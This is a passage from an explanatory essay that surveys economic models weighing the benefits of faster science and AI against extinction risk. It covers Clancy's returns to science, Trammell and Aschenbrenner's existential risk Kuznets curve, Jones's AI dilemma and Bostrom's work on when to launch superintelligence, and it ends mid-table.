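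Ord himself suggests a promising reply. Let x be the chance that the end date is fixed, q the quality of life today, and Q the quality in the final year. A year's advance gains Q − q with probability x and loses q otherwise, so the expected gain is xQ − q, which is positive if x is greater than q/Q. If the final year is ten times as good as the present, the expected gain is positive when the chance of a fixed end date is above 10%.

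But economic growth is unlikely to make a year ten times as good. One formula counts a healthy year at today's income as 2 and adds the natural logarithm of the factor by which income grows. By this formula, a tenfold rise in income makes a year only 2.15 times as good, so the required chance rises to about 46%. For a year to be ten times as good, income would have to grow 66-million-fold. A much larger population could make up the difference, but only for people who count additional lives as a gain.

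Another reply is that skipping a year also avoids that year's state risk. If the yearly hazard is h, the skip is worthwhile when the rest of the future is worth more than 1/h years like this one. For a hazard of one in a thousand, that is 1,000 years. Growth models in which richer societies buy more safety give a further reason to move quickly through a dangerous period. Skipping time does not reduce a step risk in this way.

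Ord finds two other arguments for faster progress less convincing. Progress might protect humanity from natural disasters, but the fossil record suggests that these carry less than a one in 1,000 chance of extinction per century, so progress could reduce the risk only slightly. Progress might also keep society stable, if societies that stop advancing tend to decline. That would be a reason to raise growth from 2% a year, but perhaps not to push it past 5%.

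The argument also changes for anyone who thinks the present year has negative value, for example because the suffering of animals on factory farms outweighs the good in human lives. If progress will eventually end factory farming, then skipping a year is a gain even if the end comes sooner, though few advocates of progress would want to defend progress on those grounds.

Ord's argument concerns speeding up every kind of progress at once, which nobody can do. But it also poses a problem for people who favour advancing only some kinds, because if advancing everything would be bad and advancing some parts would be good, then advancing the rest must be even worse. Ord suspects that the harmful parts may include much of science, technology and the economy, and that the parts worth advancing may be moral and institutional.

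### The price in dollars

The value of faster progress is easier to estimate over a few decades. In *A little progress is worth a trillion dollars*, the economist Matt Clancy (2026) considers one year in which American income per person grows by 2.1% instead of 2%. Income per person is about $90,000, so the extra 0.1% makes each American $90 richer that year. Later growth builds on the higher base, so they stay at least $90 richer in the years that follow. The average American has 25 working years left, so 340 million people each gain $90 a year for 25 years, a total of $765 billion.

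Clancy assumes that medical progress also runs 5% faster that year, which adds 0.005 years, or 1.8 days, to each life. At $282,000 per year of life, the low end of the official American range, those days are worth another $479 billion. The total is about $1.2 trillion, and a more detailed model gives the same figure.

The same arithmetic gives the cost of a slowdown. One year of growth at 1.9% instead of 2% would cost Americans about $1.2 trillion. A year with no progress would cost about $25 trillion, or roughly ten months of national income. These figures attribute all growth to technology and exclude the harm it does.

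Estimates of the return on research are also high. *Why We Fund Both Progress and Safety*, published by Clancy's employer, the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, cites a calculation by the economists Ben Jones and Larry Summers that a dollar of research and development returns about $14 to society. Estimates that count the benefits to other countries are higher. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Clancy put the return on science at $70 per dollar. At that rate, making the $360 billion spent on science each year 10% more productive would be worth about $2.5 trillion a year.

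### A year of science against a year of danger

The benefits of faster science have to be weighed against the harm it might do. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) compares an extra year of science with a year's delay to dangerous biotechnology. He supposes that scientific advances will eventually let small groups, or even individuals, design viruses far deadlier than natural ones. He calls the period that follows the time of perils, using the phrase more narrowly than usual. Pausing science for a year postpones this period by a year. The delay has value because something else, perhaps advanced AI, may transform the world first and remove the danger.

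He introduces the model with a parent whose child will be born just as the danger begins. Let d be the extra chance of dying in each year of danger. If the child dies during the extra year of danger, the grandchild is never born, so the family's expected loss from a year of science is 2d lifetimes. The benefits of science arrive slowly, so only the grandchild receives them. The grandchild's income rises by 0.25%, which adds 0.125% to lifetime welfare under the formula above, and longer life adds another 0.261%. The year of science is worth the danger if 2d is less than 0.386%, or d is below about 0.19% a year.

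The full model covers everyone on earth, and two of its assumptions favour a pause. First, Clancy estimates that science takes 20 years to become technology in rich countries and another 54 to reach the average person in the world, whereas an engineered virus could spread everywhere within months. Second, he assumes a 2% chance each year that the world changes so much that past trends no longer apply, most likely because of AI. The old trends therefore have a 74% chance of still holding when the danger begins, after 15 years, but only a 22% chance when the benefits arrive, after 74 years.

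If nothing threatens civilisation, the benefits of science outweigh the harms as long as the added mortality stays below a threshold of 0.13 to 0.15% a year, depending on how the model treats health. The upper figure is equivalent to about one and a half times the 2021 death toll of covid-19 every year. An earlier version of the report put the threshold at 0.2 to 0.5%.

To estimate the likely danger, Clancy used forecasts from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and the rest were mostly specialists in the dangers discussed. Participants made forecasts, debated them within their own group and then with the other, and revised them. Clancy took the median answers of up to 89 superforecasters and 14 biosecurity experts and worked out what they imply for the time of perils.

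| | Superforecasters | Biosecurity experts |
|---|---|---|
| Added mortality per year | 0.0021% | 0.0385% |
| Equivalent in covid-scale pandemics | One every 48 years | One every 2.5 years |
| Extinction risk per year | 0.00016% | 0.02286% |
| A pause pays if the future is worth more than | 19,000 to 91,000 years of present welfare | 95 to 470 years of present welfare |

Mortality alone does not justify a pause under either group's estimates. The superforecasters' estimate would have to be about sixty times as high to reach the lower threshold, and the experts' about three and a half times as high. The experts' margin is small, given that the two groups' estimates differ by a factor of 18.

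### When the danger includes extinction

The two groups' estimates of extinction risk differ by a factor of more than 140. The break-even value of the future, shown in the last row of the table, is very nearly the benefit of a year of science divided by the yearly extinction risk. In the version of the model that Clancy prefers, a year of science is worth about 0.03 years of the whole world's present welfare, or eleven days. On the experts' figures it is worth about eight days, because the added deaths offset some of the benefit. For the superforecasters, the break-even value is 0.03 divided by 0.0000016, or about 19,000 years.

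A year in which everyone is ten times as rich counts for 2.15 present years, so about 9,000 such years would be enough to make up the 19,000. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years. If humanity can expect to last anywhere near that long, and future people count as much as present ones, then a pause is better even on the superforecasters' numbers.

Discounting the future can avoid this conclusion. For a constant population whose income grows by 1% a year, Clancy's formula values the future at roughly 1/r + 0.005/r² years of present welfare, where r is the yearly discount rate. The table below compares the results with the break-even values of 95 and 19,000 years. The table's first discount rate is the lowest in the American government's 2023 guidance, and the second comes from an earlier study of research spending.

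| Discount rate per year | Value of the future in present years | On the experts' figures | On the superforecasters' figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 130 | Pause, narrowly | Continue |
| 0.2% | 1,750 | Pause | Continue |
| 0.05% | 22,000 | Pause | Pause, narrowly |

Critics of the report object that discounting at a constant rate has absurd results over long periods. At 1.1% a year, a person living 10,000 years from now counts for about 10^−48 as much as a person today. By that rule, someone living 10,000 years ago should have preferred a trivial benefit to themselves over the existence of everyone now alive.

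Defenders reply that the discount reflects ignorance about the future rather than indifference to it. Nobody 10,000 years ago could have known how their choices would affect us. This is a good answer for most choices but a weak one for extinction, because its main effect on later generations is easy to predict. Humanity might die out anyway, which justifies a discount rate equal to the yearly chance of extinction. Clancy derives a rate of about 0.08% from Ord's estimates of the risk from causes other than AI, which would make the future worth about 9,000 years. The future would be worth more if humanity became safer.

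Uncertainty about the rate is also a reason to choose one towards the low end, as the economist Martin Weitzman argued. Someone who thinks 1.1% and 0.05% are equally likely should average the values of the future that the two rates imply, which gives about 11,000 years. Averaging the rates themselves gives only about 325 years.

Counting only people already alive avoids this dispute over distant generations, but it does not show that faster science is worth the risk. In Clancy's model, the danger begins after 15 years and the benefits take 74 years to reach the average person, so most people alive today would bear the added risk and miss most of the gains. People in rich countries would fare better, because new technology reaches them after about 20 years.

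The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research, published three evaluations of the report in 2024, including Hinge's *Evaluation 1 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024) and Lewis's *Evaluation 3 of “The Returns to Science”* (2024). They examine its parameters and modelling choices.

### How far to trust the forecasts

Clancy thinks there is about a three in four chance that the superforecasters are closer to the truth than the experts. One of his reasons is that participants also had to predict one another's answers, and those who did this best gave lower risks. Among the superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4%, and the worst fifth at 7%. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so someone whose own view is close to the average will predict the others well, whether or not the average is right.

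Clancy's second reason is that some people seem to be pessimistic in general. Participants who worried most about AI also gave a 0.14% chance that an asteroid, supervolcano or other natural event would kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, compared with 0.01% among those who worried least. He finds it plausible that pessimists choose to study catastrophes, but sees no obvious reason for optimists to be drawn to forecasting contests. This is fair evidence of bias, though it does not show how much of a 140-fold gap bias explains.

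His third reason is the experts' forecasting record. In a 2014 study, specialists estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. The low ends of their estimates add up to 1.23 attacks and the midpoints to 2.75, but apparently only one attack took place. However, if the true expected number had been 2.75, there would still have been about a 24% chance of one or none.

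The superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and may therefore have underestimated the danger of engineered pandemics. In the 2022 tournament, their median forecast was that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, while the experts' was 2030. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Progress in mathematics may not carry over to biology, but Clancy expects engineered pandemics to become more likely partly because AI can supply expertise that would-be attackers lack.

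Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how one asks for them. In a comment on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a post about the tournament, a reader cited a finding that members of the public gave extinction estimates about a million times lower when asked for odds instead of percentages. The reader wondered whether superforecasters and experts would show the same effect. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because dividing an extinction estimate by ten multiplies the break-even value of the future by about ten.

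The time of perils is also partly Clancy's construction. Forecasters gave the chances of large pandemics by 2030, 2050 and 2100, and he used their answers to derive when the danger jumps and by how much. Most of the changes in estimated risk over time are smaller than the disagreement among forecasters, and he calls them weak evidence that the forecasters expect such a period.

No one can score a forecast for 2100 in time to use it, but the tournament shows what informed people believe after hearing the other side. They still disagreed, which makes the results useful for finding out which disagreements matter. Their disagreement about extinction can change Clancy's conclusion, but the one about mortality does not.

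### Clancy's verdict

Clancy concludes that faster science is very unlikely to be bad on balance. He gives the experts a 25% chance of being right. If they are, he sees only a 50% chance that slowing science could still delay the danger, since the necessary discoveries may already be published, and a 50% chance that faster science would fail to end the danger sooner. Multiplying these gives about a 6% chance that faster science is not worth the extinction risk.

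He grants that large losses in those few cases could outweigh the gains in all the others, but he declines to calculate the balance because he distrusts models so far removed from experience. A rough calculation is still informative. A 6.25% chance of the experts' yearly extinction risk gives an expected risk of about 0.0014%. The benefit of faster science is nearly 0.03 years of present welfare, so the expected loss is larger than the benefit if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years of present welfare.

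This leaves out the equally likely case in which the experts are right but faster science shortens the dangerous period. If faster science removes as much extinction risk in that case as it adds in the bad case, the two effects cancel and faster science is again the better choice. Clancy's conclusion therefore depends heavily on whether faster science would bring safety sooner.

His evidence on this point is encouraging but indirect. Medical research tends to follow the burden of disease, and about 5% of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned covid-19. The biosecurity experts' forecasts imply that the yearly chance of a large engineered pandemic will fall from 0.41% in 2030–2050 to 0.13% towards 2100. But nobody knows how much of that fall the experts credited to science, and the rush to study covid-19 was a response to a pandemic that civilisation easily survived.

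The report also excludes danger from AI, on the ground that companies outside academic science drive AI development. In an earlier model, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered research that brings forward a technology like advanced AI. Such research could have much larger returns, but the organisation saw a stronger case for reducing the technology's risks than for speeding it up.

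Clancy recommends funding faster science and protection against its dangers as separate goals, much as a government can cut taxes to encourage growth while subsidising clean energy. This assumes funders can tell the two apart. The mathematician John von Neumann doubted this in 1955, writing that useful and harmful technologies are too entangled for anyone to "separate the lions from the lambs". He thought attempts to separate them might work for half a decade. Clancy answers that several years of separation could be very valuable if AI is about to transform the world.

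Clancy's model also suggests a test for research that protects people but brings the danger closer. If the research advances the danger by a year, it must cut the yearly extinction risk by about 2% to avoid raising the total risk, because people in the model spend about fifty years in danger on average and an extra year adds a fiftieth. Clancy estimates that a typical year of science lowers ordinary mortality by only 0.26%. If science in general reduced extinction risk at the same rate, it would fall well short of 2%, but research aimed directly at stopping pandemics might pass the test.

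## Growth models in which technology both creates and removes danger

In Clancy's model, events outside science usually end the dangerous period, so a year of faster science lengthens it. Faster science can instead shorten the period if research itself leads out of the danger. Suppose humanity has to pass through technologies that carry a hazard of 1% a year before it reaches safe ones. At today's pace this takes 50 years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 and the chance of survival is e^(−0.5), or about 61%. At twice the pace it takes 25 years, so the cumulative hazard is 0.25 and the chance of survival rises to 78%.

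The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024) prove a general version of this result in *Existential Risk and Growth*. They assume that the hazard rate, δ(A), depends only on the level of technology, A. The risk at each level is then the hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so cumulative risk is the integral of δ(A)/s(A) over A, where s(A) is the speed at which technology advances through that level. A higher speed makes the fraction smaller, so moving faster cannot raise the total.

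Slowing down may not lower cumulative risk. If the hazard never falls towards zero, cumulative risk is infinite and a catastrophe happens sooner or later at any speed. If the hazard falls fast enough for cumulative risk to be finite, every acceleration reduces it. Stopping is the worst course in this model, because a society that stops at a hazard of 1% a year has less than a 1% chance of lasting 500 years. Going back would not help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard may have been lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

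Acceleration can look like a mistake to the people living through it if the next technologies are more dangerous than the present ones, because the yearly risk of catastrophe rises sooner even though the total risk over all years falls. The result also concerns only whether a catastrophe ever happens, not when. If a catastrophe is certain in the long run, acceleration can shorten civilisation's expected life, and Ord's worry about lost years fully applies.

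### When protection keeps its own pace

The theorem applies only when everything that affects the hazard speeds up. To show what can happen otherwise, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard be A·x, where A is technology and x falls with time t as 1/(1+t)², whatever researchers do. The factor x might stand for policies and safety tools that improve independently of their work.

If A grows as (1+t)^0.5, the hazard is (1+t)^(−1.5). Its sum over all future time is 2, so the chance of survival is e^(−2), or about 13.5%. If technology grows faster, with A rising as (1+t)^1.5, the hazard is (1+t)^(−0.5). This falls so slowly that its sum is infinite, and the chance of survival is zero.

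Smaller changes in speed follow the same pattern. The table shows the effect of doubling or halving the speed of technology, protection or both, starting from the case with a 13.5% chance of survival.

| Course | Cumulative risk | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 2.00 | 13.5% |
| Both twice as fast | 1.00 | 36.8% |
| Both half as fast | 4.00 | 1.8% |
| Technology alone twice as fast | 2.57 | 7.6% |
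| Technology alone half as fast | 1.62 | 19.7% |
| Protection alone twice as fast | 0.81 | 44.4% |

Doubling the speed of both the dangerous and the protective technology halves the risk, as the theorem requires. But acceleration helps only if protection speeds up too, and slowing only the dangerous technology raises the chance of survival. Speeding up protection alone works best, so in this example a society that can choose what comes first should do that instead of speeding everything up.

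How closely this example matches the real world depends on the kind of protection. Vaccines and disease detectors would probably arrive sooner if all research sped up, but laws and treaties mostly would not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner are optimistic because they think policy responds to wealth, so that a society that grows faster will also start protecting itself sooner.

### Why richer societies might buy more safety

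The economist Charles Jones had already studied how wealth affects the willingness to take risks. In *Life and Growth* (Jones, 2016), he compares research to Russian roulette. Each generation decides whether to do research, which usually raises consumption but has a small chance of killing everyone in that generation. Research is worth the risk if

g > v·π/(1 − π),

where g is the growth it brings, π is the chance of disaster, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In a later paper, Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, puts v at about 6 for Americans today, since they value a year of life at around $250,000 and consume about $40,000. For growth of 2%, they should therefore accept a risk of at most about one in 300.

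How much welfare rises as people get richer depends on γ, economists' measure of how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, as in Clancy's formula. If γ is 2, the gains shrink so fast that welfare approaches a ceiling. Starting from v = 6, even infinite consumption would then make a year of life only one-sixth better than a year today.

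When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. Doubling consumption raises v from 6 to 13 and cuts the acceptable risk from one in 300 to one in 650. As consumption grows, eventually no realistic gain is worth the danger, and research stops. Research also stops if γ is 1, but only once people are far richer. It can continue forever only if γ is below 1.

Jones then adds research that saves lives. Growth in consumption no longer has to stop, because scientists and workers can move from raising consumption to saving lives. A 2013 draft of *Life and Growth* gives the example of consumption growth slowing from 4% to 1% a year. The growth of GDP, which also counts life-saving goods, does not slow.

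Trammell and Aschenbrenner apply the same reasoning to existential risk. If people sacrifice more for safety as they get richer, risk may rise and then fall. They call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who thought inequality followed such a path as countries developed. Aschenbrenner had already suggested in the first version of *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019) that humanity might be near the top of the curve, advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend much on safety.

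In the 2024 version, the hazard rate is

δ = k·A^α·x^β,

where k is a constant, A is the most that society could consume with its technology, and x is the share it actually consumes. It gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky production process or paying for pandemic detection. Three conditions shape the result:

- α > 0, so better technology is more dangerous if society goes on consuming the same share.
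- β > α, so a richer society can keep its consumption steady, devote all its additional capacity to safety and end up safer than before.
- β > 1, so the first sacrifices buy the most safety.

If α = 1 and β = 2, the hazard doubles when technology doubles what society could consume and people consume all of it. If they keep their old standard of living instead, x falls to a half and the hazard is 2 × 0.5², or half what it was. They could also consume 20% more than before and still face a hazard 28% lower.

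A planner chooses x to maximise welfare over time, discounting the future. At first an extra unit of consumption is worth more than the safety gained by giving it up, so x stays at 1 and the hazard rises with technology. Later the planner gives up a growing share of consumption and the hazard falls. Humanity has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if γ is above 1. Otherwise the hazard falls too slowly for its total over time to be finite, or settles at a constant level.

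### How much acceleration helps

Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with γ = 1.5, growth of 2% a year and a hazard today of 0.1% a year. Their simulation starts in 1949, and they chose the other numbers so that the hazard peaks about 25 years from now. In the simulation, the chance of surviving indefinitely from today is about 65%. A sudden, permanent ten-year advance in technology raises this chance by 0.7 percentage points.

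That is a small gain for ten years of progress. Cutting the hazard by 2.6% at every future date would produce the same gain, and cutting it by 10% would add nearly three points. So even in a model favourable to acceleration, a modest improvement in safety does more than a large general acceleration.

Risk also declines slowly. With these numbers, the hazard eventually falls by only 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. A commenter in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2019 draft, asked why the draft's graphs span hundreds of years when most discussions of AI risk look 20 to 100 years ahead. If AI speeds up growth, both the wealth effect and the dangerous technologies would arrive sooner.

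The model does give a strong reason not to let growth fade. If technology grows as a power of time, t^k, survival is possible with these numbers only if k is greater than 5. The planner also starts protecting people before the growth arrives, because people who foresee a richer future have more to lose.

### Danger from the advance itself

So far the danger has come from possessing technologies, but step risk comes from each experiment along the way. If each of ten experiments has a 1% chance of ending in catastrophe, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving all ten, whether they take ten years or five. Stopping for good avoids the remaining experiments, but Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, which models AI development, that a pause removes step risk only while it lasts.

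The example of the ten experiments assumes that each is equally dangerous at any pace. Trammell and Aschenbrenner relax this assumption with an exponent ζ, so that doubling the pace multiplies the yearly step hazard by 2^ζ. If ζ is 1, the pace doesn't affect the total risk. If ζ is 2, doubling the pace quadruples the yearly hazard but halves the time it lasts, so the total risk doubles. This could happen if researchers had no time to learn from one experiment before starting the next. If ζ is below 1, running experiments together is safer than running them in sequence.

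Policy can make acceleration safer here as well, because a higher hazard gives the planner more reason to spend on protection. Once this spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers step risk if ζ is less than 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 in the simulation. However, this generous limit depends on the assumption that one safety effort can cover many experiments. Monitoring sewage for new diseases works that way, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge this and say that other plausible models would probably give a different answer.

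Aschenbrenner and Trammell have qualified their conclusion more over successive versions of their paper. In an earlier 2024 abstract, they wrote that acceleration typically lowers the risk of a catastrophe ever happening (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024). In the December 2024 version, they limited this claim to "sector-neutral" acceleration. In the December 2025 version, they conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is "typically positive and may easily be high" (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025). Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

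According to a passage from the full paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), faster growth raises step risk if the hazard grows more than proportionally with the pace of experiments. There may then be a limit to how fast society can safely grow, but the safest rate is still above zero if there is any state risk.

A positive rate can still be lower than today's. Suppose a dangerous range of technologies takes 50 years to cross at the present pace, with a state risk of 0.2% a year, or 0.1 in total. The table gives the chance of getting across when ζ is 2, for a small step risk, which adds 0.025 to cumulative risk at the present pace, and a large one, which adds 0.4.

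| Pace | Small step risk | Large step risk |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the present pace | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Half the present pace | 80.9% | 67.0% |
| Present pace | 88.2% | 60.7% |
| Twice the present pace | 90.5% | 42.7% |

The safest pace is twice the present one if the step risk is small, and half if it is large. In both cases, stopping in the dangerous range is eventually fatal because state risk accumulates without limit. The model therefore gives a strong reason against permanent stagnation, but it cannot show whether research is now too fast without an estimate of how step risk changes with the pace of research.

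### AI as a gamble

Jones asks how much extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify. In the working paper, published in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024), he supposes that using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. He calls the risk figures "completely made up" and uses them to show what the decision to use AI depends on.

Society should continue until v, the value of a year of life divided by yearly consumption, equals the growth rate divided by the hazard. Here that ratio is 10% ÷ 1% = 10, and v is 6 today. If γ is 1, v rises only with the logarithm of consumption, so consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, for v to reach 10. If γ is 2, v reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher.

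| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use | Consumption multiplied by | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly (γ = 1) | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| Sharply (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| More sharply (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

If the yearly extinction risk is 2% instead of 1%, the growth rate divided by the hazard is 5. Since v is already 6, society should stop at once, whichever value of γ is right. One percentage point of uncertainty about the hazard can therefore make the difference between forty years of AI and none. People would also disagree because their circumstances differ. Someone who consumes little has more to gain from growth and a lower v, so they should be more willing to accept the risk than someone rich.

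Jones also considers a single gamble taken when society adopts AI. With γ at 2, the largest acceptable extinction risk is 4.9% if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year. It is only 7.1% if AI delivers infinite consumption immediately, because welfare has an upper limit that ordinary growth would approach anyway. But if AI raises growth to 10% and also halves the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk rises to 29%. Extra years of life do not lose value as extra consumption does, and Jones treats the risk of dying in a catastrophe like any other risk of dying.

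Under the same formula, the acceptable gamble rises from 4.9% to about 9.6% if AI does not affect ordinary mortality but ends an existing extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the figure Trammell and Aschenbrenner use. Jones's model leaves out this benefit, which supports their complaint that earlier work treated stagnation as perfectly safe. The benefit depends on AI removing the older dangers, which the model doesn't show it would do.

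When Jones gives more weight to the future by lowering the discount rate, the extinction risk worth accepting for infinite consumption falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, because the future lost to extinction counts for more. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%. The birth rate stays constant in that example, so a lower death rate makes the population grow permanently faster, and its total welfare becomes enormous. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

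These results assume that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would reject this assumption, which would lower the acceptable risks. He also leaves out the option of delaying AI until it is safer, so his figures apply only to a choice between using AI as it is and not using it.

### What a competent planner would spend

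In a companion paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive and asks what protection is worth. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than annual GDP per head, which is about $85,000. This calculation counts only people already alive.

How much to spend also depends on how much spending reduces the risk. In the main case, AI carries a 1% extinction risk over the next decade, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

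Jones repeated the calculation ten million times with randomly chosen assumptions. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of them, because the risk was low or the spending ineffective. He notes for comparison that Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during covid-19, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, although he doesn't claim that this was the right amount.

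The case for some spending is stronger than the case for any particular amount. Jones cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median answer was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, so assuming a 1% risk is cautious. But his assumptions about how effective the spending would be are guesses, and Gan points out that nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the hazard.

Actual spending suggests that governments are not behaving like the planner in these models. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Ord's estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk. They think this is probably a great underestimate, since it omits the cost of regulations and work aimed mainly at smaller disasters. Even a hundred times that amount would be $10 billion, far below what Jones recommends for AI alone (one percent of American GDP is about $290 billion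 a year).

The Kuznets curve in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model depends on policy. Growth reduces risk in the model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner, so they say their result is no argument against regulating risky technologies. The model therefore does not support acceleration without that regulation.

Acceleration can help even when planning is imperfect. Suppose that governments always value the future at a tenth of what they should. With the numbers in the simulation, they would begin making sacrifices roughly seventy years late and then tolerate about six times the hazard. The hazard would still fall as they grew richer, so faster growth would still bring safety sooner, but far fewer civilisations would survive until then. Acceleration becomes harmful if policy falls further behind as technology speeds up, as in the example where protection does not speed up with technology.

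### Rivalry and the time of perils

Governments may also fail to buy safety because they fear one another. In the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, objected that fear of conquest or of falling behind a rival can lead countries to spend on dangerous technology "no matter how high consumption levels are".

The objection weakens the mechanism behind the wealth effect. Suppose that a weapons programme adds 0.1 percentage points a year to everyone's risk of extinction, but lowers one country's risk of destruction by a rival by 0.5 points. That country gains from the programme whether its people are rich or poor, because it is trading one risk to their lives for another. If the rival starts a similar programme, the advantages may cancel out, leaving only the added risk of extinction.

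Wealth gives both countries more to lose, which may help them agree on limits, but each would still need a way to check that the other is complying. Growiec and Prettner (2025) make a similar exception in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They expect the Kuznets curve to hold unless something such as a lack of coordination prevents it. The model has a single planner with no rival, so it cannot show how likely that exception is.

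The time of perils hypothesis holds that existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that this hypothesis is probably false and shows how much depends on whether it is true.

If the risk stays at 20% per century forever, humanity can expect only four more centuries' worth of value, and cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% adds a tenth of a century. If the danger instead lasts two centuries and then falls to 0.1% per century, the same cut adds about 16 centuries. If the danger lasts ten centuries before falling, the cut adds less than three. Protection today therefore has the enormous value its advocates often claim only if the perilous period is short and the later risk is very low.

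Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for the hypothesis, according to *Summary*, a digest of his later paper *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that Aschenbrenner's original model tied risk to consumption, whereas advances in technology plausibly cause the most worrying risks. A society could then consume cautiously and still face growing danger from its scientists' discoveries.

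Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe their newer model answers this objection, because technology now raises the hazard directly. It does answer the objection as stated, but the condition that β is greater than α still guarantees that a richer society can buy more safety than its new technology takes away. They concede that if this condition fails, a catastrophe is unavoidable unless consumption falls to zero, and the speed of growth makes no difference to survival.

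The condition probably holds for some dangers and not others. An engineered virus has to spread between people, so a rich society could pay for sewage monitoring, clean indoor air and stocks of protective equipment. It is much less clear what it could buy to protect itself from a weapon that anyone could make from common materials and that destroyed its target before anyone could respond.

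## Models of how long to wait before going further

Suppose a technology is worth having but dangerous to introduce, and each year of safety research makes introducing it somewhat less dangerous. Waiting another year is worthwhile only if this reduction in danger exceeds the danger of the extra year itself, as the earlier formula for state and step risk showed. In 2021 Damon Binder built a small model of this trade-off for superintelligent AI, which Bostrom (2026) summarises in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The model's rule is to keep waiting while the yearly percentage increase in the chance of a safe launch exceeds the yearly percentage risk from background dangers.

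Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of ending in disaster, and this risk falls by a fifth each year. One person in 40, or 2.5%, dies each year of ordinary causes. In the first year of waiting, the chance of a safe launch rises from 80% to 84%, a relative gain of 5%, which outweighs the 2.5% loss. In the fourth year the gain is only 2.3%, so waiting that year does more harm than good.

| Years waited | Launch risk | Chance of living until the launch | Chance of surviving both |
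|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 100% | 80.0% |
| 1 | 16.0% | 97.5% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 10.2% | 92.8% | 83.3% |
| 5 | 6.6% | 88.2% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 2.1% | 77.9% | 76.2% |

If h is the yearly risk while waiting and the launch risk shrinks at a continuous rate r, the best time to launch is when the launch risk has fallen to h/(h + r). Here h is 0.025 and r is −ln(0.8), or 0.223, so the best time to launch is after 3.07 years, when the risk has fallen to about 10%. This calculation leaves out the value of the years people live while they wait. Bostrom's fuller formula includes it, which raises the answer only to 3.2 years.

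In this example, a mistake of a year or two matters little, but the choice of h matters a great deal. Suppose the only cost of waiting is a 0.1% yearly chance of human extinction from other causes. It is then best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 0.45%, which takes 17 years, and humanity's chance of surviving the wait and the launch is 98%. Two people who agree on every technical question can therefore differ by fourteen years on how long to wait, because one counts every death during the wait and the other counts only human extinction.

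### When only the living count

Bostrom's 2026 paper counts every death among people now alive but gives no weight to people who might be born later, who dominated his argument in *Astronomical Waste*. On average, people alive today have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a well-behaved superintelligence would develop medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years.

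If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching at once gives people more expected years than never launching if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds whenever x is below about 97%. Jones's example, in which doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%, rests on the same arithmetic. Bostrom compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. He rejects the more common comparison with Russian roulette because a person who declines to play roulette is safe.

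The 97% threshold depends heavily on the distant years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years, it falls to 44% if future life is discounted by 3% a year (the middle rate in Bostrom's later calculations), because the later centuries then count for almost nothing.

The threshold also applies only to a choice between launching now and never launching. If people can wait, they should often do so even when the risk is much lower than the threshold. The next table applies Bostrom's formula, without discounting, to a launch risk that starts at 50%.

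| Yearly fall in the launch risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
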